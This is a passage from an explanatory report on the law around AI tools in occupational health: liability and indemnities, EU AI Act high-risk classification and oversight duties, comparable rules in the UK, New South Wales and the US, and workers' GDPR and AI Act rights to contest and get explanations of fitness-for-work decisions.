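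The EU has no equivalent rules for claims that depend on fault, such as a negligence claim against the safety professional. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act is enough. The AI Act sets duties for providers and deployers but gives an injured worker no general right to compensation.

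### What an indemnity clause changes

Software contracts often include an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse someone for a loss, and a cap on what the vendor will pay. Fisher Phillips advises employers to negotiate suitable indemnities and watch for narrow limits on vendors' liability.

Under the Product Liability Directive, such clauses cannot reduce what a vendor owes the injured person, but they can change who ultimately bears the cost. Suppose the power line company and the vendor are both liable for the €600,000, and national law would otherwise split it equally. The worker claims the full amount from the company. Without a cap, the company could recover €300,000 from the vendor. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's subscription of €6,000, and the court enforces the cap, the company recovers €6,000 and bears €594,000.

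If the company has instead promised to indemnify the vendor for any claim arising from its use of the tool, the worker may sue the vendor and win, but the company will have to reimburse the vendor. The vendor would then have little financial reason to fix the missing heat warning. A buyer should ask the vendor to indemnify it for claims arising from faults the vendor knew about.

No contract can transfer the criminal responsibility of the employer or the professional. A self-employed physician should check that their professional insurance covers decisions made with AI, because a bankrupt vendor cannot pay an indemnity.

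### Workers excluded without good reason

Most liability rules require an injury, which the crew member has. An electrician who loses their job because a tool wrongly classed them as unfit may have lost only wages. The Product Liability Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. It covers lost income only when the loss results from one of these. An excluded worker might therefore have a claim against the vendor if they develop clinical depression, but not if they only lose income.

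Suing the professional can be difficult too. In a 1998 British case, a doctor reviewed a questionnaire for the bank Abbey National and advised that a job applicant with sickle cell disease was likely to have more absences than average. The bank didn't hire her, and the Court of Appeal held that the doctor owed her no duty of care over the lost job. A physician who is unsure about a worker thus faces more legal risk from clearing someone who then falls than from wrongly excluding someone. If juries also punish doctors who overrule a tool, physicians might follow a tool that recommends too many restrictions even when they disagree with it.

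Discrimination law, however, limits when employers can exclude workers for safety reasons. In the United States, an employer may exclude a worker with a disability as a "direct threat" only if there is a significant risk of substantial harm that reasonable accommodation cannot remove or sufficiently reduce. The employer must individually assess the worker's present ability to do the job safely, using current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. It must consider how long the risk will last and how severe, likely and imminent the harm could be.

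A score based on other people's records, such as the back-injury score from the first section, does not by itself meet this requirement. A physician could use a flag as a reason to examine someone, but would still have to find out how that person's back responds to that job and whether a hoist would solve the problem.

Although it did not concern AI, litigation against the railway company Union Pacific shows what can happen when an employer applies a standard rule to many workers. From 2014 the company required workers in many jobs to report events such as seizures and heart attacks, then reviewed whether they were fit for duty. Workers alleged that the company's medical staff decided mainly from files, without examining the workers, and restricted people whose yearly risk of sudden incapacitation they estimated at above 1%.

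Suppose 1,000 workers each have a 1% risk of being incapacitated in a given year. About ten will be, and if this is equally likely at any hour, two or three of those cases will happen during working time, which takes up about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. Restricting all 1,000 workers would prevent those two or three cases, but it would also restrict more than 990 people who would not have been incapacitated at work. That might be justified for people who drive trains through cities, but much less so for people who repair radios in a depot, and a single risk threshold would treat both groups the same.

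In 2019 a federal judge in Nebraska allowed more than 7,000 workers to sue as a class. A court of appeals reversed this in 2020 because deciding whether the policy discriminated would require separate inquiries into many different jobs. It did not rule that the policy was lawful, but workers had to bring their claims one at a time. The legal requirement to assess workers individually therefore made it harder to challenge a policy that allegedly failed to do so. People wrongly excluded by a widely used tool could face the same obstacle, even if one software fault affected them all.

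Vendors may sometimes be liable under American discrimination law. In a case about hiring software, also outside occupational health, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could face discrimination claims as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. The ruling let the case proceed and did not find that Workday had discriminated. The agency theory would apply best to a fitness-for-work tool when the employer had in effect let the tool make the decision.

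EU law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for workers with disabilities. In January 2024 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a Spanish lorry driver who had become permanently unable to do his usual job after an accident at work. Spanish law allowed his employer to end the contract automatically, but the court held that the employer first had to consider accommodation, such as moving him to another post. An employer that dismissed an electrician solely because an AI tool rated them unfit would face the same objection, even if the tool was right that the electrician could not work on pylons.

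## Laws that require human oversight of AI at work

The EU AI Act sets duties that vendors and employers must meet before a worker is harmed, whereas liability rules take effect afterwards. The Act bans a few uses of AI and leaves most others largely alone. High-risk systems fall between these two groups and must come with documentation, logs and human oversight. The Act's classification of a tool is therefore the first thing that determines whether a physician can demand its error rates or an employer has to appoint a competent reviewer.

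A tool can be high-risk in two ways. It may have a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes several uses in employment. Or it may be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of a regulated product, if the law on that product requires an outside body to assess the product.

The most detailed interpretation of these rules is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have been published by early December, so the Commission could still change the examples in the draft.

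| Tool | Probable classification | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| LLM proposing fitness decisions | High-risk, most clearly for job applicants | A broad reading of the draft's exclusion for purely medical systems |
| Camera system scoring workers' safe behaviour | High-risk if the employer sees individual scores | Using it only to warn people of danger |
| Fatigue detector | Not high-risk under Annex III if used only for safety | Using it in appraisals, or building it into a machine's safety system |
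| LLM drafting a general risk assessment | Not high-risk | Adding advice about named workers |

### Why a human reviewer does not change the classification

Under Annex III, whether a tool is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission holds that human involvement cannot change this purpose. A vendor of an LLM that proposes fitness-for-work decisions can't escape the rules by stating that a physician must check each one, because human oversight is a duty that follows from a high-risk classification.

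Similarly, the draft treats an AI system as intended to make decisions about workers even if a person formally decides, as long as that person relies significantly on its output. Otherwise, a service could exempt a tool from the rules by having someone approve its output without reading it.

### Fitness decisions

Annex III covers AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people. In an example close to occupational medicine, the Commission classifies as high-risk a system that measures the eyesight and reaction speed of would-be pilots and determines which flights they are eligible to fly. An LLM that judges whether applicants for an electrician's job are fit to climb pylons should be high-risk for the same reason. Recruitment also includes checks on people hired only provisionally.

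For people already in work, Annex III of the EU AI Act covers AI systems intended to make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, promotion or dismissal. It also covers systems intended to allocate tasks based on personal traits, which the Commission interprets as including disability. Occupational health decisions can have such effects, since a finding of "unfit" can end a job, and a ban on night shifts changes a worker's hours and often their pay.

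Two passages in the draft suggest the opposite. The first excludes AI systems that employers use "purely and exclusively for medical and safety reasons". It appears in a discussion of monitoring and evaluating workers, but its last sentence removes such systems from the whole Annex III entry on managing workers. If the exclusion is that broad, the same eye test could be high-risk for an applicant but not for a pilot who is already employed. The second passage describes a decision as attributable to the employer, whereas an occupational physician is supposed to judge independently.

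The stronger argument is still that these tools count as high-risk. Employers use fitness verdicts to change or end people's work, so the tool's purpose is not purely medical. Most vendors will also want to sell the same product for checks on job applicants. But a court could decide that a tool intended only for periodic checks is not high-risk.

### The exception for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III tool if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment. The provider decides whether the exception applies, but must document its reasons and register the tool in an EU database, where buyers can look it up.

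Software that sorts medical records by type or finds duplicates performs a narrow procedural task. Software that finds the legal rules relevant to a job does preparatory work. An LLM that proposes "fit with limitations" goes beyond preparatory work, because the European Commission regards a specific recommendation on a case as playing a decisive role.

Such an LLM couldn't use the exception anyway, because Article 6(3) excludes profiling. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health or their ability to perform a task. The exclusion probably applies even when the physician decides first and the LLM then looks for mistakes. Software that flags contradictions in finished work can normally be exempt, but not if it finds them by evaluating the worker's health. The exclusion doesn't apply to a tool that only corrects the language of a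 finished certificate.

Vendors can't avoid the rules by dividing a tool into parts. If an LLM extracts facts from a medical file and a second AI module turns them into a suggested verdict, the Commission would assess the two as one system. A physician may find this design easier to check, but it doesn't change the classification.

### When a health service becomes the provider

The physician in the Italian study used Perplexity Pro, a general product. The European Commission says that if a provider presents an AI system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

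If the provider excludes such uses but a health service drafts fitness decisions with the product anyway, the service may itself become the provider in law, because it has changed the product's intended purpose. It would then need technical documentation, accuracy tests and a risk management system, which few small services could produce.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the original provider in such cases to tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and to give it technical access for testing where relevant. But the original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A service that did so anyway would take on a provider's duties without any right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

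### Cameras that score safe behaviour

Annex III also covers AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission counts compliance with workplace rules as behaviour, and it includes predictions of who is likely to break them. A camera system that gives each warehouse worker a weekly safety score and sends it to a manager is therefore very probably high-risk. It also profiles workers, so the provider can't use the Article 6(3) exception.

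A camera that sounds an alarm when anyone steps into a forklift's path protects people on the spot and evaluates nobody. The draft excludes systems like this, which are used only for safety, from the high-risk rules. Classification is harder when an employer uses individual scores only to choose who needs training and calls this a safety purpose. If poor scores can later affect a promotion or a disciplinary hearing, the purpose is no longer exclusively safety. An employer that wants to stay outside the high-risk rules should collect results by location instead of by person, which would also show where the building needs a barrier.

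### Fatigue and the ban on emotion recognition

Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission notes serious doubts about the science behind these systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Workers are also in a weak position to refuse such systems.

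The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, gait or way of typing. Software that infers anger from the wording of an email falls outside the definition, though it may still count as monitoring behaviour under Annex III. The Act allows software to detect a smile but not to infer from it that the person is happy.

The Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions, so neither the ban nor the Annex III entry on emotion recognition applies to a detector that warns a lorry driver who is falling asleep. The Commission gives almost the same example. But if a transport manager uses the same fatigue readings to evaluate drivers' performance, the detector may be high-risk as a monitoring system.

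A detector might also be high-risk if, as well as detecting current drowsiness, it labelled a driver as probably having sleep apnoea. Annex III covers systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics, and the draft's examples include one that detects early signs of disease from the way patients walk.

The medical and safety exception to the ban is narrow. In separate guidelines from February 2025, the Commission said the exception does not cover general monitoring of stress at work, or systems for detecting burnout or depression there. An occupational health service therefore cannot scan employees' faces for signs of burnout, even to help them. Systems that do qualify are exempt from the ban but are normally high-risk. One example might be a system that detects panic in a worker inside a tank so that colleagues can get them out.

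### Risk assessments that an LLM drafts

An LLM that drafts a general risk assessment evaluates jobs and places, and Annex III, which is an exhaustive list, has no entry for that. The entry on critical infrastructure would not apply even at a company that builds electrical networks, because the European Commission limits it to components that directly protect the infrastructure and excludes tools that only inform or support people.

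The Act's treatment of occupational health is weakest here, because the vendor of a risk-assessment tool has none of the high-risk duties on accuracy, logs or oversight, even though an omission in a risk assessment can endanger a whole crew. Under the Act, employers that use any AI system must support their staff's AI literacy, but since the July amendment they do not have to guarantee a particular level.

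EU employers still have a duty to assess risks properly, whatever software they use. If the LLM also advises which named workers should stay off a task, the provider has to reconsider whether Annex III of the EU AI Act applies.

### Medical devices and machinery

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, preventing or monitoring disease in individuals. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an outside body, and if it uses AI, that requirement makes it high-risk under the AI Act. An AI tool that reads hearing tests for signs of noise damage probably qualifies, but one that lists suitable tests for all electricians probably does not, because its output does not concern an individual patient.

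Tools used for fitness decisions are harder to classify as employment tools or medical devices. Deciding whether someone may climb a pylon is not a diagnosis, but it may require an LLM to interpret symptoms and test results. The classification matters because the provider of an Annex III employment tool checks its own compliance, while most medical device software that informs diagnosis needs outside approval.

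Until July 2026, machinery came under the AI Act in the same way. The European Commission's examples of safety components include a camera system that detects a person in a robot's work area and stops the robot. A fatigue detector that stops a forklift when its driver falls asleep would also be a safety component.

To avoid overlap with the Machinery Regulation, the July amendment moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, where most of the high-risk rules do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

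Trade unions objected to weaker rules for AI in machinery, partly out of concern about a lack of records, as in Ståhl and Romani's example of the faulty forklift brake. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on logs and human oversight, and would address much of this concern if they do so faithfully. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, also requires some safety software to record data on its decisions and keep it for a year. But manufacturers keep this data so that authorities can check compliance, and the regulation gives an injured driver no right to see it.

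The unions have stronger grounds for concern about employers' duties. The amendment lists the parts of the AI Act that the new machinery rules must reflect, but the list omits Article 26, which requires deployers to appoint competent overseers. Older EU law still requires employers to train workers to use machines safely, but it doesn't specifically require them to appoint anyone with the competence and authority to overrule an AI system.

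### What the oversight duties require

Four articles of the AI Act matter most to the professional who reviews the output of tools that remain fully within the high-risk rules. The deployer may be the employer or an outside health service.

| Article | What it requires | What it leaves to the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 12: Logs | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | Recording the reviewer's own findings and reasons |
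| 13: Information | Instructions explain the tool's purpose, accuracy, known risks and how to interpret its output | Testing it on local jobs and workers |
| 14: Human oversight | The design lets people understand, question, override and stop the tool | Finding out whether reviewers catch errors |
| 26: Deployers' duties | Overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Setting the time per case and arranging site visits |

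The EU AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law requires longer. This is too short for health surveillance. If a tool omits a yearly hearing test, nobody may notice until the next one is due, and by then the service could have deleted the log. The Act also requires logs to show who verified the result when a system identifies people remotely by their faces, but it has no such rule for tools that assess fitness for work.

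Under Article 13, a physician would get much of the information that vendors now withhold. The instructions must state the level of accuracy at which the provider tested the tool and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without setting a figure. The buyer still has to ask what the provider measured, because a provider could report excellent agreement with one physician whose earlier verdicts were in the files, as may have happened in the Italian study.

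Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since even doctors trained in AI did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. For remote face identification, the Act usually requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It doesn't require a second person to confirm a fitness-for-work decision, even one that stops an electrician from working in their trade.

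Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closest to making reviewers accountable in practice, because it requires them to have authority and support as well as competence. It doesn't specify how long a review should take or whether the reviewer must have seen the workplace, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A regulator could reasonably find that a physician with four minutes per file lacks the necessary support, but the occupational health service could reply that the Act sets no minimum review time.

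The July amendment added Article 26 to the topics on which the Commission must issue guidelines. Those guidelines could require deployers to record how long reviews take and to test whether reviewers find planted errors. Requiring a fixed number of minutes per review would work less well, because a routine check on an office worker needs less time than a decision about whether someone with seizures can work on pylons. Deployers that breach Article 26 can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for small companies.

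### When the duties start

The European Union has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the text in the Official Journal of 24 July 2026. The rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. On a plain reading, a fitness tool that is also a medical device would have to meet the December 2027 date. The postponement does not affect the ban on emotion recognition.

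Many tools will be exempt from the rules for longer. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, they apply only once its design changes significantly. Selling a single unit before then is enough to exempt later units, so a vendor that sells its first copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. The exemption also covers deployers, so a health service using that model would have no duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

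Hosted LLMs may lose this exemption quickly, because their providers keep replacing the underlying model. Whether a new model is a significant change in design will probably depend on how differently the tool behaves. A buyer can avoid the question by writing the duties in Articles 12 to 14 and 26 into its contract now.

### The United Kingdom and New South Wales

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, applies the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 to AI as it does to other sources of risk. It expects employers to assess uses of AI that affect health and safety and to reduce the risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

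This approach covers LLMs used to draft risk assessments, which the AI Act leaves out. A British employer that uses one has to consider what happens if it misses a hazard. But the employer doesn't have to keep logs of the LLM's output or obtain its error rates, so an inspector may find little to examine.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 restricts significant decisions about individuals that are based on health data and made without meaningful human involvement. A physician who approves AI-drafted fitness-for-work assessments without reading them would hardly be meaningfully involved.

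Healey and colleagues warn that some tools are also medical devices in Britain. Under regulations from 2002, much stand-alone software falls into the lowest risk class, so the manufacturer can declare its own compliance. The regulator has said it intends to move many such products into higher classes that require outside assessment. Until it does, a product may appear on the public register without having been independently tested.

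In Australia, the New South Wales parliament amended the state's work safety law in early 2026 to cover "digital work systems", which include algorithms, AI and online platforms. Businesses must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the way such a system allocates work does not endanger workers. They must consider whether it leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance targets, intrusive monitoring or discrimination. The amendment also lets union officials with entry permits inspect a system when they suspect a breach. Parliament left the start date to a later proclamation, so employers need to check which parts are in force.

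The New South Wales duty concerns results and does not require a reviewer. If software assigns a crew too many repairs on a hot afternoon, the business can't defend itself merely by showing that a supervisor approved the schedule. This is an advantage over a rule that only requires someone to be in charge. But the duty focuses on how systems allocate work, so it fits a scheduling tool much better than it fits an LLM that drafts a medical surveillance plan.

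### American laws on who may refuse a claim

Some US states require a qualified person to make certain medical decisions, although these laws concern payment for treatment, not fitness for work. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which has applied to health insurers since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional, not an AI tool, to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Any AI tool the insurer uses must also consider the patient's own medical history and may not rely solely on data about a group.

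California has a similar rule for injured workers that predates LLMs. When an employer's insurer reviews a request for treatment under workers' compensation, only a licensed physician competent in the clinical question may refuse or change it on medical grounds. A 2025 Texas law on insurance reviews goes further and prohibits automated systems from making an adverse decision, even in part. That wording raises the question of whether a doctor who reads an AI summary before refusing a claim has let the system make part of the decision.

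These laws protect people from refusals by software but let it approve claims more freely. That makes sense for insurance, where a mistaken approval mainly costs money, but clearing an unfit electrician to climb may be fatal. A comparable law for fitness decisions would have to require a physician both to clear workers and to refuse clearance.

Requiring a doctor to review a decision also doesn't guarantee that the doctor reads the file. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used software to refuse more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many states already required a doctor to review such refusals, and each of these claims had a doctor's name on it. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said the system helped it pay doctors faster.

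## What workers must be told and how they can contest a decision

A doctor's signature does little for a worker who doesn't know an AI tool was involved, or who sees the tool's mistake but cannot get it corrected. *Ethical Considerations of Using Machine Learning for Decision Support in Occupational Health* (Six Dijkstra, Siebrand and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented case to examine the problem from the worker's side.

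Tom, a 54-year-old team leader at a car plant, feels tired and has put on weight. He sees a health professional hired by his employer. After the assessment, the professional prints and reads out a list of recommendations from a tool trained on employee records from many companies. The list includes physical training, a change of diet and a mental health programme. Tom objects that he isn't mentally ill, only worn out by a recent reorganisation. His company is short of money and selective about whom it employs, so he fears for his job. The professional wouldn't have suggested the mental health programme and wonders whether to persuade Tom to accept it.

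### Autonomy, benefit, harm and justice

Six Dijkstra and colleagues examine the case under four principles of medical ethics, starting with respect for autonomy, which requires a free and informed choice. Tom's choice is poorly informed because neither he nor the professional knows how good the advice is. The tool also keeps learning from new data, so it may later use his records in ways that nobody could have described when he agreed to the assessment.

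Beneficence means acting in the worker's interest. Good practice combines research evidence, professional expertise and the worker's values, and the tool affects all three. Its evidence changes with each update, the professional needs new skills to interpret it, and Tom is less likely to trust advice that nobody can explain to him. He has also attributed his tiredness to the reorganisation, and the tool may not have had that information.

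The third principle, avoiding harm, involves weighing benefits for the group against risks to one person. Tom's colleague Jack has kept his job largely because of an earlier assessment, but he is upset that his results may have helped train the tool, because he didn't expect this when he agreed to scientific use of his data.

A tool could make decisions fairer by judging everyone by the same standard, without a professional's prejudices. But a profile leaves out whatever is unusual about a person, and an employer could use profiles to exclude groups of workers whose treatment doesn't seem worth the cost. Six Dijkstra and colleagues accept that preventing discrimination may make a tool's predictions less accurate. That loss can be acceptable, since a slightly less accurate recommendation of a fitness course does much less damage than an unfair dismissal.

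They recommend developing tools with better data and input from everyone affected, having ethics committees review the research, and teaching professionals how the tools work. All three would make a bad recommendation from a tool less likely, but none gives Tom a way to challenge one.

### Why consent is weak at work

The workers whose records trained Tom's tool had signed an "open consent", which allowed scientific use of their data without specifying the purpose. They could withdraw at any time, but deleting someone's data can be difficult, and people who have left their employer stay in the database.

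Consent is weak at work mainly because refusing may have bad consequences for the worker. An electrician who declines an AI-assisted assessment may worry that the employer will suspect them of hiding something. European data protection authorities therefore generally regard consent as a poor legal basis for handling employees' data.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, allows the use of health data for occupational medicine without the worker's consent, provided that someone bound by professional secrecy is responsible. This is more honest than asking workers for consent they can hardly refuse, but their protection then depends on that person's duty of secrecy.

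Healey and colleagues tell British services to get explicit consent for processing data with AI, and their checklist suggests offering opt-outs during consultations. An opt-out is useful if the service can offer the same appointment without the tool and doesn't tell the employer who opted out. Few workers will opt out if it means waiting two months for a certificate.

### When health data serves management

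Function creep is the use of a technology for purposes its developers didn't intend. Suppose an occupational health service asks drivers about their sleep to treat sleep apnoea. A year later, the employer connects the answers to its scheduling software to keep tired drivers off night shifts. The year after that, a manager uses the same answers to choose whom to make redundant. Each step is small, and the scheduling change may prevent accidents, but drivers might not have answered frankly if the form had said their answers could be used to decide redundancies.

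Six Dijkstra and colleagues cite an Australian case in which the lawful linking of health records let third parties see people's health information without those people knowing. Tom's fear that his employer or insurer will learn about the mental health recommendation is therefore reasonable, though his case is invented and can't show how often this happens.

The contract should name each permitted use of the data and require a new review, with workers' representatives, before anyone adds another, because a rule that data may serve only "health and safety" would not have stopped the scheduling software. The service can also delete data it no longer needs, such as the questionnaire once it has treated the apnoea, so that no manager can use the answers.

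### What the employer may see

An employer normally receives the fitness conclusion and any restrictions, but not the diagnosis. It may also receive results for the workforce as a whole. In Italy, the physician presents these results in anonymous form at a yearly meeting, according to the Veneto regional government.

Health reports about small groups can identify individual workers. The Italian electrical network site had one warehouse worker in the study, so a report on the health of "warehouse staff" would describe that person. It had two office staff, so a report that half of them had high blood pressure would concern one of two people. Six Dijkstra and colleagues note that job, task and years of service can identify someone even without a name. A tool that produces such reports should combine small groups or leave them out.

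A tool that the employer runs can breach the separation in less obvious ways. The IT department may be able to read the uploaded files or the saved prompts. An LLM asked to justify a restriction may write "because of insulin-treated diabetes" in a field that the supervisor can see. A company chatbot with access to shared folders may tell a manager why an electrician can't work on pylons. Even without the medical file, software could guess a diagnosis from the restriction and the dates of absences.

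Since 1970, Italy's Workers' Statute has barred employers from checking employees' fitness for work themselves. An employer that doubts someone's fitness can ask a public body to assess it. *Ricorso avverso il giudizio del medico competente (Art. 41 D.L.gs 81/08)*, a page from ATS Brianza, a public health agency in Lombardy, describes this procedure and workers' appeals. A human resources department that asked an LLM to judge an electrician's fitness from absence records would probably break the 1970 rule.

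The safest arrangement is for the health service to run the tool on its own account and send the employer only the certificate. The employer may still pay for the tool, but it shouldn't have an administrator's password.

### Four European rights

A worker in the EU can use four rights, roughly in this order:

| Right | What the worker gets | Main limit | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice (AI Act, Article 26) | Knowledge that a high-risk system is in use | No information about its accuracy | From 2 December 2027 |
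| Access (GDPR, Article 15) | A copy of their data and, for automated decisions, the logic | The logic is guaranteed only for solely automated decisions | Now |
| Protection from automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | A general ban, with human intervention and a chance to contest where exceptions apply | Doesn't apply if a person really decides | Now |
| Explanation (AI Act, Article 86) | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Covers only certain high-risk systems | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably from December 2027 in practice |

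Article 26 requires an employer to inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. An outside health service isn't the workers' employer, but the article also requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Informing representatives is valuable because they can ask for error rates on everyone's behalf, while an individual electrician would have to raise the subject during a medical examination.

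Italy's Law 132/2025 already gives people a right to know when AI is used in their health care, and it requires employers to tell workers about AI in cases defined by an earlier law on automated systems. Italian workers therefore don't have to wait until December 2027 for these rights.

None of the four rights fits a general risk assessment well, because a list of hazards for electricians isn't a decision about one person. Workers have to use older rights instead. In Italy, the workers' safety representative can obtain the assessment, must be consulted on it, and can complain to the authorities if the protective measures are inadequate. A crew that notices the assessment omits summer heat should therefore go to its representative.

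### Getting the file

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, an electrician can ask for a copy of the personal data the health service holds about them. This should include a draft verdict an LLM wrote about them, since an opinion about a person is also personal data. The first copy is free. In Italy, the data protection authority treats the occupational physician as responsible for this data independently of the employer, so the request can go to the physician.

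The service normally has a month to answer a worker's request for their file, and can take two more if the request is complex. The Italian appeal deadline is 30 days, so a worker who waits for the file before appealing may lose the right to appeal. Services could avoid this by providing the tool's draft and the physician's reasons with the certificate.

For decisions that rest solely on automated processing, Article 15 also guarantees "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) determine how far this right extends. Both concern credit scores, which resemble fitness scores in that one organisation calculates the number and another acts on it.

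### When a score counts as the decision

In the CJEU case *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that only its customers made decisions.

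Article 22 of the GDPR applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The CJEU held that the credit score met all three. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low, so the score played a determining role even though a bank formally made the decision.

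The court also worried that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked. An electrician could face the same problem if the physician says the score came from the vendor and the vendor says the physician made the decision.

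Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum on constitutional law, points out that the result rests on a factual finding about what banks did with low scores. For a fitness score, a court would similarly need to know what the physician did with the bad ones. Suppose a tool flags 100 of 1,000 workers as unfit for heights, and three physicians each review all of them:

- The first glances at the score and restricts 98 of the 100.
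- The second examines everyone and restricts 60.
- The third also restricts 98, but examined each worker and wrote down a judgement before opening the score.

All three physicians clear the 900 workers whom the tool didn't flag. The second physician therefore agrees with the tool on 96% of workers, despite clearing 40 of the 100 workers it flagged.

For the first physician's patients, the score is very probably the decision. The third physician has the same numbers but doesn't depend on the score, a difference that only the notes can show. In a 2023 case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked for this kind of evidence and found that Uber hadn't shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

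The GDPR allows solely automated decisions based on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both require suitable safeguards. Consent is a weak legal basis at work, so without such a law the first physician's service would probably be acting illegally. The CJEU described Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if no worker complains.

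The CJEU does not appear to have applied this reasoning to a physician, and a service would argue that a doctor with a duty to judge independently differs from a bank clerk. That argument is good for the second and third physicians but weak for the first, who has the duty but didn't perform it.

### What an explanation must contain

The second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent also suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

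An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the agency should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer.

The CJEU chose a different standard, under which the person has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Even when the system is complex, the organisation's explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used and how. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.

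The court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. For an electrician, such an explanation might read: "The tool used your job title, your blood pressure and two fainting episodes, on 3 and 4 March. With only one episode, it would have classed you as fit." The electrician fainted only once and can reply that the clinic entered the episode twice, so this explanation is much more useful than a formula would have been.

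The reasons an LLM gives may not be the ones it used, so the service should run the file again without the second fainting episode before sending such an explanation. If the verdict doesn't change, the sentence about the episodes is wrong.

If an organisation thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests. A vendor can still protect its code, but it can no longer decide alone to withhold everything from the electrician. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

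### Explanations when a physician really decides

These GDPR rights apply only when a decision is solely automated. If a physician examines the electrician properly before accepting the tool's advice, the decision no longer meets that condition, so the electrician gets a better assessment but loses the guaranteed right to learn about the tool's logic.

Article 86 of the AI Act fills much of this gap because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies to Annex III systems other than those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The affected person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the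 decision.

Article 86 gives the worker a right to an explanation from the deployer that made the decision. If an outside health service uses the tool, the service must explain the finding of "unfit", but the employer that later dismisses the electrician has used only the certificate and may owe no explanation under that article. If the employer is the deployer, the worker has to ask the employer to explain a medical decision whose details the employer shouldn't know, which is another reason for the health service to run the tool.

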